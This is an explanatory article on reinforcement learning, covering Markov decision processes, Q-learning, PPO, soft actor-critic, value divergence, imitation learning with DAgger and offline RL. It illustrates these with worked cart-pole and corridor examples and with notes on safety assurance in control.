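# Reinforcement learning: learning by exploring an environment, and its use in complex and safety-critical control

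## What is reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. Nobody shows it the right action. Engineers have trained controllers this way for legged robots, high-altitude balloons and the magnets that hold the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. The method suits jobs where it is easier to say what a machine should achieve than how it should do it. Because the behaviour comes from a search and no engineer wrote it, the method is awkward to use in an aircraft or a chemical plant, where somebody has to show in advance that the controller is safe.

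The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines reinforcement learning as the problem of learning a mapping from states to control actions in order to maximise a cumulative numerical reward. Every term in that definition can be illustrated with one small machine.

### Once round the loop

A cart runs on a short, straight track, carrying a rigid pole hinged at its foot so that it can tip left or right. The task is to push the cart so that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the track. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto used a simulated version with a one-metre pole weighing 100 grams and a track 4.8 metres long.

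Each pass through the loop takes a fiftieth of a second. The agent, which is the learning program, receives four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and the rate at which that angle is changing. The policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing, turns those numbers into an action, in this case a push of 10 newtons to the left or to the right. The agent has to push every time, so the pole never stands still for long. The environment (cart, pole, track, gravity, friction) then responds to the push, and the agent receives a reward and four new numbers, which it uses in the next pass.

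Anything the agent cannot change at will counts as part of its environment. On a real robot, this includes the motors and sensors, even though they are part of the machine.

In the 1985 experiment, the agent received a reward signal only when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track, often after hundreds of pushes, and the signal did not show which push had been the mistake. Even so, the agent typically needed only about 70 attempts to keep the pole up for 10,000 steps, or about 3.3 minutes. Selfridge and colleagues divided the possible readings into 162 regions, and the agent had to choose a push for each, so the policy could be written out as a table. There were 2¹⁶² possible policies, far too many to try one by one. A modern agent usually uses a neural network instead of a table.

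### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1.

A state meets the "Markov" condition if, once you know it and the current action, knowing the earlier history doesn't help you predict what comes next. The four cart-and-pole numbers meet this condition. The angle alone would not, because a pole leaning three degrees and falling needs a different push from one leaning three degrees and swinging back up.

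A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Some policies always choose the same action in the same state. A little randomness is useful during training, because an agent that never varied its actions would not learn about the alternatives.

The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

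Suppose the designers set a reward of +1 for each step the pole stays up and −10 for a fall, and the pole stays up for two more steps and falls on the third. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (−10) = −6.2. With γ = 0.5, it is 1 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −1. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so the return is 1 and the coming fall does not affect the choice of push.

The discount factor and the length of each time step together determine how far ahead consequences matter. At 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, a reward two seconds away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, while a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1 per cent. That is long enough for balancing a pole, but far too short for controlling a furnace that takes an hour to warm up, unless the designers also choose a longer step.

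An episode is one complete attempt, from a starting position to an end such as a fall, after which everything resets. Some tasks, such as running a refinery, have no natural end, so a plain sum of their rewards could grow without limit. Discounting keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

The value function is the expected return from a given state under a given policy. Value can differ sharply from reward. A pole that leans far over and is still falling earns the same +1 as an upright one, but its value is much lower because the −10 is close. Value also depends on the policy, so a lean that is harmless under a skilled policy may be almost certain to end in a fall under a clumsy one. A second version of the function gives the expected return from a given state when a given action is taken first. Anyone who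 had this version for the best possible policy could find the best push by comparing the values of the two pushes. In practice nobody has it at the start, and most learning algorithms spend much of their effort estimating it.

Real sensors seldom measure the whole state of the world. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the state of the world, the observation the agent receives, and an internal state that the agent updates after each observation and passes to its policy. If the observation reveals the whole state, all three are the same and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Otherwise, it is partially observable.

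Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. Its sensors might report how fast each joint is turning but not the joint's angle. The angle can't be determined from a single reading, but it can be found by adding up past readings. Control engineers usually handle such gaps by keeping a running probability estimate of the hidden state, most famously with the Kalman filter. Reinforcement learning researchers more often feed the policy its last few observations or build memory into the neural network. Both approaches often work well, although the general problem is provably intractable, so no efficient method can solve every case.

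### No answer key and no written rule

Most machine learning in everyday use is supervised, meaning that each training input comes with its correct answer. To learn to balance a pole this way, a program would need a list of states, each labelled "left" or "right" by someone who could already balance the pole. Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith trained a pole-balancer from such a teacher in 1964. A few years later, Donald Michie and Roger Chambers turned the same task into reinforcement learning by removing the teacher and leaving only the failure signal.

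Unlike a label, which gives the right answer whatever the learner did, a reward only scores the action the agent took. It doesn't show whether another action would have scored higher. The agent's actions also determine which states it meets next, so there is no fixed dataset to collect beforehand. Murphy adds that the generality of reinforcement learning complicates it further. A designer can make many different assumptions about the environment and has just as many choices for the agent's internal state and the form of its policy, and the right combination depends on the application.

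An ordinary feedback controller is also a policy in the sense above, since it maps states to actions. For example, a control engineer might balance the pole by setting the push to a weighted sum of the four readings and working out the weights from the equations of motion. The engineer derives this rule from a model of the machine, whereas a learning algorithm adjusts its rule until the rewards improve.

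The two traditions also tend to state the goal differently. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, written for control engineers, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) divided control problems into two kinds. In a tracking problem, the machine has to follow a reference, such as a set temperature or a planned path. In an optimal control problem, the kind reinforcement learning addresses, it has to make some quantity as large or as small as possible, and nobody needs to know the path in advance. Their example was a walking robot, whose designer may be unable to specify how each limb should move but can easily ask for forward motion, balance and no damage. They conceded that tracking had proved easier to analyse and compute, and gave more reliable controllers in many applications.

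Sutton and colleagues called the method "direct" because it can improve a policy without first building a model of the system. A project that uses it often needs a model anyway, because trial and error on real hardware is slow and sometimes dangerous. Developers commonly train the agent in a simulator and then move the finished policy to the machine, as *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes. Somebody still has to write the equations of motion for the simulator, though the learning algorithm usually treats them as part of the environment.

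### Feedback twice over

Reinforcement learning has two feedback loops. In the first, the policy chooses an action based on the current state, and that action affects the next state. In the second, the rewards change the policy over the course of training. On the cart, the first loop runs 50 times a second and corrects the pole, while the second turns a policy that drops the pole at once into one that holds it up for minutes.

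The second loop can be fast. When Vernade and colleagues trained the Half-Cheetah robot, a standard algorithm adjusted the policy at almost every step, using a batch of 256 stored experiences each time. The robot still took about 200,000 steps to learn to run.

Developers then have to decide whether to stop the second loop. In many applications they freeze the policy after training, so it still reacts to every disturbance it senses, but its rule for reacting no longer changes. The alternative is to let the policy keep learning while it is in use.

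A policy can be frozen after training or allowed to keep learning, and both options have drawbacks. Vernade and colleagues deployed a runner with a frozen policy and, after 200,000 steps, halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. Performance dropped drastically because the policy kept applying torques suited to the stiffer joints. In a 1985 experiment with a pole balanced on a cart, Selfridge and colleagues made the pole ten times heavier and let the agent keep learning. It mastered the new pole after an average of 20 further failures, compared with 86 for an agent learning from scratch. Each failure was a dropped pole, which is harmless in a simulation, but similar failures could damage a real machine.

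Aviation regulators treat the distinction as basic. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses the terms "learned" AI for a system that stays static in operation and "learning" AI for one that goes on adapting, and it calls for separate methods of safety assurance for the two. The test is whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control. The agency's concern about the adapting kind, which Military & Aerospace Electronics quoted in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, is that a system may adapt for the worse and so weaken the safety case it started with. (Some engineers say "offline" and "online" learning for this pair. In reinforcement learning, "offline" usually means something else: learning from recorded data, with no new interaction.)

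A middle option is to combine a learned policy with an adaptive controller, which retunes itself as it runs. Control engineers have built such controllers since the middle of the last century, and Vernade and colleagues placed one beneath a frozen policy. The policy chose target angles for the joints, and the adaptive controller worked out the torques and corrected for the change in friction. The robot ran properly again, but to make the combination work, they had to alter the adaptive controller in a way that gave up the mathematical guarantees it has for simpler, linear systems.

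### Where the method came from

The oldest source of reinforcement learning is the psychology of animal learning. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Reinforcement learning also draws on dynamic programming, a mathematical method that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. It finds the best action in every state from the values of the states that may follow. The method needs the transition probabilities in advance, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem Bellman named the curse of dimensionality.

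Temporal-difference learning connected the two lines of work. It corrects a prediction by comparing it with the prediction made one step later, without waiting for the final outcome. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used an early form in 1959, and Richard Sutton presented it as a method in its own right in 1988. In 1989 Chris Watkins combined it with dynamic programming in Q-learning, an algorithm that needs no model of the environment.

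Neural networks made reinforcement learning practical for large problems. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, far too many to list in a table. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro trained a network to estimate their values from games the program played against itself. Larger networks learned to play Atari video games in 2015 and Go in 2016, and to control the fusion magnets in 2022.

Much of this work was done in computer simulations, which Vernade and colleagues say led to a lasting difference in habits between reinforcement learning researchers and control engineers. Reinforcement learning researchers could run millions of simulated trials, often with no safety limits, and they judged success by benchmark scores. Control engineers worked with physical plants and expected a proof of stability before they would count a new controller as a contribution.

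## How does an agent turn rewards into a policy?

When the pole falls, the reward doesn't show which push caused the fall, and the last fifty pushes may all have been sensible attempts to recover. Working out how much each action contributed to a later reward is the credit assignment problem.

The simplest solution, called the Monte Carlo approach, is to wait until the episode ends and credit each action with the whole return that followed it. Bad pushes precede falls more often than good ones do, so the difference shows up eventually, but only after many episodes. A value function lets the agent find mistakes sooner. If one push takes the pole from a state with value 40 to a state with value 35, the drop shows that the push was a mistake, well before the pole lands. But the agent has to learn the values too, from the same delayed rewards.

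### The Bellman equation

A return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the state after it. Averaging over everything that could happen next gives the Bellman equation for a policy's value function V:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here E is the expected value and s′ is the next state. The equation links the values of neighbouring states, and temporal-difference learning relies on that link.

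The version of the value function that scores an action as well as a state usually goes by the letter Q. For the best possible policy it satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can solve these equations by policy iteration, which alternates between computing Q for the current policy and changing the policy to pick the action with the highest Q in every state. With finitely many states and actions, this process ends at an optimal policy. Vernade and colleagues describe many reinforcement learning algorithms as approximate forms of policy iteration that use data in place of the unknown probabilities.

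### Q-learning in a corridor

Q-learning replaces the expected value in the second equation with whatever happened on the latest step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a target built from the new reward and the next state's estimate. The step size η sets how much of the gap the update closes.

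In a simple example, an agent starts in the left cell of a three-cell corridor and can step left or right. Stepping right out of the third cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other steps earn nothing. The values start at zero and are updated with a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. The agent always moves right.

In the first episode, the first two steps change nothing, because both the reward and the next cell's value are zero. The third step raises the value of moving right in cell 3 to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the second episode, cell 3's value is no longer zero, so cell 2's value becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. Cell 3's value then rises to 0.75. Cell 1's value stays at zero until the third episode, when it becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.225), or about 0.10.

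| Value of moving right | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 episode | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After 2 episodes | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After 3 episodes | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After 10 episodes | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value spreads backward from the reward, one cell per episode. A step size of 1, which Murphy uses in a similar grid, would bring each cell to its final value as soon as value spreads to it. This works only because nothing in this corridor is random. When rewards vary, a smaller step size averages out the random variation.

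Learning is slow when reward information moves back only one state per episode and a task lasts hundreds of steps. A common remedy is to add up several observed rewards before using an estimate for the rest, which moves the information back several states at a time. Another is to keep a fading record of recently visited states, called an eligibility trace, and use each new prediction error to correct the estimates for all of them at once.

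Because the update uses the maximum over possible next actions, whichever one the agent actually took, Q-learning can estimate the best policy from the behaviour of a worse one. This is called off-policy learning, and its data can come from older versions of the policy or from the logs of an existing controller. An on-policy method such as SARSA uses the next action the agent actually took, so it learns the value of the agent's current behaviour, including its exploratory actions.

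Taking the maximum also biases value estimates upward. Murphy gives the example of a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. Going to that state loses reward on average, but after a few tries some action will have had a lucky result, and taking the maximum will make the state look profitable. Double Q-learning reduces the error by keeping two sets of estimates, one to select the best action and the other to value it.

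### Adjusting the policy directly

The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned the Atari games, replaced the table of action values with a neural network but still took the maximum over actions. This is easy with at most 18 joystick actions to compare. But a robot's motor can apply any torque within a range, so finding the best action becomes an optimisation problem at every step. Policy gradient methods avoid this search by adjusting the policy directly.

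In the simplest case, the agent makes one choice a and receives a return G(a). The policy π depends on adjustable weights θ, and the expected return is

J = Σ π(a) G(a)

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which to nudge the weights so that J rises fastest. It equals Σ ∇π(a) G(a), which the agent can't compute without trying every action. But ∇π(a) is the same as π(a) ∇log π(a), and substituting that gives

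∇J = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) G(a) = E[∇log π(a) G(a)]

The sum is now an average over actions the policy itself chooses, so the agent can estimate it by acting. It can then make each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed.

The same trick works for a whole episode. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ, so the method needs no model of the machine. Leaving discounting aside, this gives the REINFORCE algorithm, which multiplies ∇log π for each action by the return from that step onward.

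The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a left and a right push are equally likely, and the right one returns 101 and the left one 99. If θ is the log-odds of pushing right, ∇log π is +0.5 for a right push and −0.5 for a left one. Single samples of the gradient are then +50.5 or −49.5, which average to the true gradient of 0.5. The agent would need about 10,000 pushes to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient. In a real episode, each return also depends on hundreds of other random choices.

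### What the critic adds

Subtracting 100, the average return, before multiplying removes the noise in this example. The right push then scores +1 and the left one −1, and both samples give exactly 0.5. Subtracting such a baseline doesn't bias the average, because the probabilities always sum to one, so a constant cancels out.

In a task with many states, the natural baseline is the value of the current state. Subtracting it leaves the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. An actor-critic method trains the policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that estimates state values. The critic lets the agent estimate the advantage after a single step as r + γV(s′) − V(s). If a push moves the pole from a state of value 40 to one of value 35 and earns a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99, the estimated advantage is 1 + 34.65 − 40 = −4.35,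 so the update makes that push less likely.

The critic's estimates are wrong for much of training, which introduces another source of error. Using only one real reward before relying on the critic gives a steady but biased signal, and using the rewards from the whole episode removes the bias but adds noise. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which blends the two approaches with a parameter λ between 0 and 1.

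### One update of PPO

A plain policy gradient method uses each batch of experience for one adjustment and then discards it. Repeating the adjustment on the same batch can change the policy so much that the batch no longer describes its behaviour. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which allows several passes over a batch while removing the incentive to change the policy too much. One PPO update works as follows.

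1. Several copies of the current policy act in parallel for a fixed number of steps. The program records each state, action and reward, along with the probability the policy gave to the action.
2. The critic's values turn the rewards into an advantage estimate A for every action.
3. The optimiser goes over the batch several times. For each action it computes the ratio ρ of the new policy's probability to the old one's, and it adjusts the actor to increase the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A). The clip function holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 when ε is 0.2.
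4. The critic moves closer to the returns in the batch. The program then discards the batch, and the new policy collects the next one.

Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.4 and the action's advantage is +2. Raising the probability to 0.48 makes the ratio 1.2 and the term 2.4. Raising it to 0.6 would make the term 3.0 without the clip, but the minimum keeps it at 2.4, so raising the probability past 0.48 doesn't increase the term. Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If the advantage is −2 and the ratio has risen to 1.5, the term is −3.0 instead of the clipped −2.4, so the optimiser can still increase it by lowering the probability.

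Clipping made a large difference in the original tests, which used seven simulated robotics tasks with a million steps each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping averaged −0.39, because it ended far worse than random on the Half-Cheetah task. Clipping discourages updates that move the ratio outside the range but doesn't prevent them. All actions share one network, so an adjustment for one state can push the ratio in another well outside the range. The formula also doesn't account for physical safety.

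### One update of soft actor-critic

PPO is on-policy, so every update needs fresh experience. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy, so it can repeatedly reuse past steps, which it stores in a replay buffer. SAC also rewards the policy for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. With two possible pushes, a 50–50 policy has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 policy has an entropy of 0.33. SAC maximises the sum of rewards plus α times the entropy at each step, where α is the temperature.

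The extra term stops the policy from settling on one action too early. If two pushes have Q-values of 10 and 9, the ideal policy at temperature 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.1 it picks it practically always. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, give the version now in common use:

1. The agent takes an action sampled from its policy and stores the state, action, reward and next state in the buffer.
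2. The program draws a random batch from the buffer. For each stored step, it samples a new action a′ for the next state from the current policy.
3. It computes a target, r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)], and moves the critic towards it. There are two critics, and the target uses the lower of their two values, to counter the bias that the maximum causes in Q-learning. If the reward is 1, the critics give 50 and 46, γ is 0.99, α is 0.2 and log π is −1.5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × (46 + 0.3), or about 46.8.
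4. It adjusts the actor to raise Q − α log π. The critic is a smooth function of the action, so the program can calculate directly which small change in the action would raise Q.
5. It raises the temperature if the policy's entropy has fallen below a chosen target, and lowers it if the entropy is above.
6. The targets in step 3 come from slow-moving copies of the critics, which now shift slightly towards the current ones.

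SAC reuses data, which makes it practical for training physical robots. Haarnoja and colleagues used it to train a small four-legged robot to walk without a simulator, in about two hours and some 400 episodes (160,000 steps). A three-fingered robot hand learned to turn a valve in three hours when it received the valve's position directly, while an earlier study had reported 7.4 hours for PPO on the same task. When the hand had to learn from camera images, training took 20 hours.

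### Learning a model first

All the methods so far are model-free, meaning they don't predict what the environment will do. A model-based method uses experience to learn the transitions. In the corridor, a single walk of three steps shows the agent where each step right leads and what reward it earns. The agent can then work backward from this record, setting the value of cell 3 to 1, cell 2 to 0.9 and cell 1 to 0.81, without taking another real step. The model-free agent had taken 30 steps by the end of its tenth episode, and its value for cell 1 was still 0.77.

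Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, distinguish two uses of a learned model. Dyna-style methods use it to generate simulated experience, then train an ordinary policy on both real and simulated experience. Decision-time planning uses the model to search ahead before each action, much as model predictive control does. Both typically need fewer real samples than model-free learning, though how many fewer depends on how good the model is. A policy trained on a flawed model can learn to rely on the model's errors. Many methods therefore train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

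The saving over a method like SAC is smaller than the corridor example suggests, because SAC already reuses past experience from a replay buffer. Vernade and colleagues point out that stored transitions act as a crude model, and that a buffer can match or beat learned models where accurate ones are hard to learn.

### What is guaranteed

Q-learning with a table provably converges to the values of the best policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The agent in the corridor does not meet the first condition because it never steps left. Its values for moving left stay at zero, although the correct value in cell 3 is 0.81. The error is harmless here, but if there had been a larger reward to the left, the agent would not have found it.

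A simple way to meet the condition is to take random actions with a probability that decreases over time. More directed methods add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The theorem applies only in the limit, so it doesn't bound how long learning takes or how many crashes happen along the way.

Convergence guarantees weaken when a neural network replaces the table. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that an idealised form of SAC converges, but their proof assumes a finite set of actions and exact calculations. The working algorithm approximates both main steps. Schoellig and colleagues list the stability and safety guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

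### How learning can diverge

The estimates can grow without limit when an agent combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Function approximation means that states share weights instead of having separate table entries, and bootstrapping means that the agent learns from its own estimate of the next state. Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-state example from John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy to show how value estimates can diverge. The first state has value w and leads to the second, which has value 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is w = 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is further from zero than w. Each update moves w towards this target, but the target moves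 away in proportion. If the data contain only the first state and the step size is 0.5, every update multiplies w by 1.4. A weight of 1 reaches about 29 after ten updates and 837 after twenty.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the divergence. If the values were stored in a table, updating the first state's value would not change the second's. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, which is zero. With on-policy data, the agent would visit the second state often enough for its updates to pull w back down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses this last point to explain the success of Tesauro's backgammon program, whose data came from the same self-play policy that it was evaluating. Vernade and colleagues note that bootstrapped updates provably converge with on-policy data and linear approximation, but can diverge in general when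 the approximation is nonlinear. The survey's claim that any two of the three ingredients are safe together is therefore too strong for neural networks.

DQN contains all three ingredients and still learned to play Atari. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants on 57 games. Given the rewards and discount factor, no true value could exceed 100, so any larger estimate had to be wrong. Plain Q-learning produced such estimates in 61 per cent of runs. None grew without bound, and many rose above a million before returning to plausible levels, but agents tended to play badly in runs with inflated values. Slow-moving target networks and double Q-learning both helped. Using real rewards over more steps also helped. Going from one step to ten cut the share of affected Q-learning runs from 94 to 21 per cent.

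Researchers have proved that value learning converges in some cases. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2008) gives conditions under which Q-learning converges with a linear approximation, provided the policy that collects the data stays fixed. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable variant, also with linear approximation, that uses a target network and caps the estimates. For neural networks, Murphy reports a 2024 proof that value learning converges if the network is wide enough, its final weights are bounded, and a normalisation layer limits the size of its internal signals. These proofs cover the value estimates but don't show that the resulting policy will succeed at a task such as keeping a robot upright.

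### What robotics uses in 2025 and 2026

PPO is the usual choice for robots that train in simulation. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, call it the de facto standard and note that widely used training software often supports only PPO. PPO needs more data than SAC because it discards experience after using it, but this hardly matters when a graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once. PPO also makes good use of very large batches.

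Standard SAC performs poorly in that setting. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) attributes this in legged robots to a poorly scaled range of initial actions, slow spread of reward information on rough ground, and mishandled time limits. Treating an episode that ran out of time as though the robot had fallen can bias the critic.

Tuned versions have closed the gap on some tasks. Seo and colleagues trained two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk over rough terrain under random pushes in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. They used FastSAC and FastTD3. The latter is based on TD3, an off-policy relative of SAC with a deterministic policy. Both learned much faster than PPO, which struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds. These results took many small changes, such as adding normalisation layers and averaging the twin critics instead of taking the lower value.

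In *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), a simulated space robot with two arms reached 80 per cent success in all five SAC runs and in none of the PPO runs within four million steps. PPO had learned to stay where it could collect reward without finishing the task, and changing the discount factor, the training budget or the reward did not change this behaviour. The paper attributes the result to this particular failure and cautions against treating it as a general ranking of the two algorithms.

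## What does interaction teach that a fixed dataset does not?

An agent that learns by acting produces its own training data, and the data change as its policy changes. When an agent starts learning to balance a pole on a cart, it drops the pole almost at once, so its early data are mostly of falling poles. Later the agent keeps the pole nearly upright most of the time, and the data are mostly of small wobbles and the pushes that correct them. If an update makes the policy worse, for instance by letting the cart drift towards the end of the track, the next batch of data includes the drift and the resulting crashes, so the agent can learn from them.

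A fixed dataset gains no new examples when the learner makes mistakes. Suppose engineers record a skilled controller balancing a pole that never leans more than two degrees. Even a very long recording wouldn't show what to do at ten degrees, and a slightly less skilled learner will reach that angle.

The two main ways to learn from such a recording are imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning. Imitation learning copies the recorded actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning with the expert's actions as labels. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards to search for a policy better than the one that produced the recording.

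### How one mistake leads to more

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a copied policy's mistakes can do far more harm than their frequency suggests. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average rate at which the copy's action differs from the expert's in the states the expert visits. If each mistake affected only its own step, the copy's total penalty would exceed the expert's by at most Tε. But a mistake can lead to a state the expert never visited, where the copy has no examples to follow and is likely to make another mistake. The difference can then reach T²ε.

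With an average error rate of ε = 0.001 over T = 100 steps, the extra cost is 0.1 if mistakes do not compound and up to 10 if they do. The worst case occurs when all the mistakes fall on the first step, giving a 10 per cent chance of a mistake there and none later. If the copy never recovers from that mistake, it loses all 100 steps, so the expected cost is 10 per cent of 100, or 10. If the mistakes are spread evenly and the copy still never recovers, the expected cost is about 4.9.

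Recording the expert for longer may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart around a floating track in a racing game by copying a human driver. The program kept falling off the track, and more laps of data didn't improve it, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes.

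### Asking the expert again

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

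The dataset now includes the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. On the kart track, with one lap of new data per round, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. In a second test, on *Super Mario Bros.*, the copied policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings had no examples of jumping from right beside one. DAgger learned to get free because its early policies got stuck and the expert labelled those states.

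DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's total extra cost is about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner visits. If the expert can always recover within about three steps, the cost in the example above is around 0.3. If one wrong action ruins the whole episode, u is as large as T and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

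DAgger also needs an expert who can label thousands of unfamiliar states, and it puts a half-trained policy in control of the machine. A kart can fall in a video game without harm, but failures on real hardware can be dangerous, so engineers often use a variant called human-gated DAgger, in which a person watches and takes over when the robot is about to fail.

### When copying is enough

The quadratic growth in error is less general than it seemed for many years. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that plain behaviour cloning can avoid it by training with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Summed over an episode, this loss is minus the log-probability of the whole sequence of expert actions. Minimising it therefore limits the chance that the policy departs from the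 expert anywhere in the episode, and they showed that this chance need not grow with the episode's length.

An episode containing a mistake incurs a penalty of at most T, the length of the task, so the extra penalty grows in proportion to T. Making the task four times as long multiplies the extra penalty by four instead of sixteen.

This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who held the error rate per step fixed. Under that assumption, doubling the length of a task doubles both the chance of a mistake and the number of steps it can spoil. Foster and colleagues instead held the number of demonstrations fixed. A longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer.

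Their result has conditions:

- The policy must use one rule throughout the episode. If it has a separate rule for every time step, the quadratic cost returns.
- The expert must always choose the same action in the same state. With an expert who sometimes varies, the quadratic cost is unavoidable in the worst case, although it disappears when mistakes are easy to recover from.
- The set of policies the program can represent must include the expert's.

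The last condition often fails in practice. In the Mario test, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner had only features taken from the screen.

Where the conditions hold, querying the expert during training has no general advantage over copying. Foster and colleagues confirmed in a simulated walking robot and an Atari game that copying did not perform worse on longer tasks. They still think that copying is probably unstable in practice and that interaction probably helps, but that current theory's assumptions are too coarse to explain either effect.

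Robots raise a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A copied torque is almost never exactly right, so small deviations occur at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some smooth, stable systems with simple experts, the error of a broad class of simple learned policies grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this in the worst case. For example, if a machine multiplies any uncorrected deviation by 1.1 at each step, a one-millimetre error becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. These are worst cases, and the walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous actions.

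### Actions missing from the data

Offline reinforcement learning can in principle do better than the people or controllers it learns from, because the data include the rewards that their actions earned. It typically fails by overestimating the value of actions that are not in the data.

The cause is the maximum in the Q-learning update. A neural network produces a value for every action, including those absent from the data, and some of these estimates will be too high. Suppose the recorded push in some state is worth 40, and the network estimates the other push at 55 when it is really worth 20. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target for the previous state becomes 1 + 0.99 × 55, or about 55.5, when it should be 40.6. Further updates carry the error backward, just as they carried the reward back through the corridor. An agent that could act would try the second push, find that it was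 poor and lower the estimate, but an offline learner cannot try it.

A pricing simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows how badly reinforcement learning can do when it has only a fixed dataset. A shop has 30 units of perishable stock to sell over 20 periods and chooses among ten prices. Each method learned from 500 recorded episodes. Fitted Q-iteration, which applies the ordinary update repeatedly to the fixed data, earned 24.7 per cent of the best possible return, while copying the recorded prices earned 96.8 per cent.

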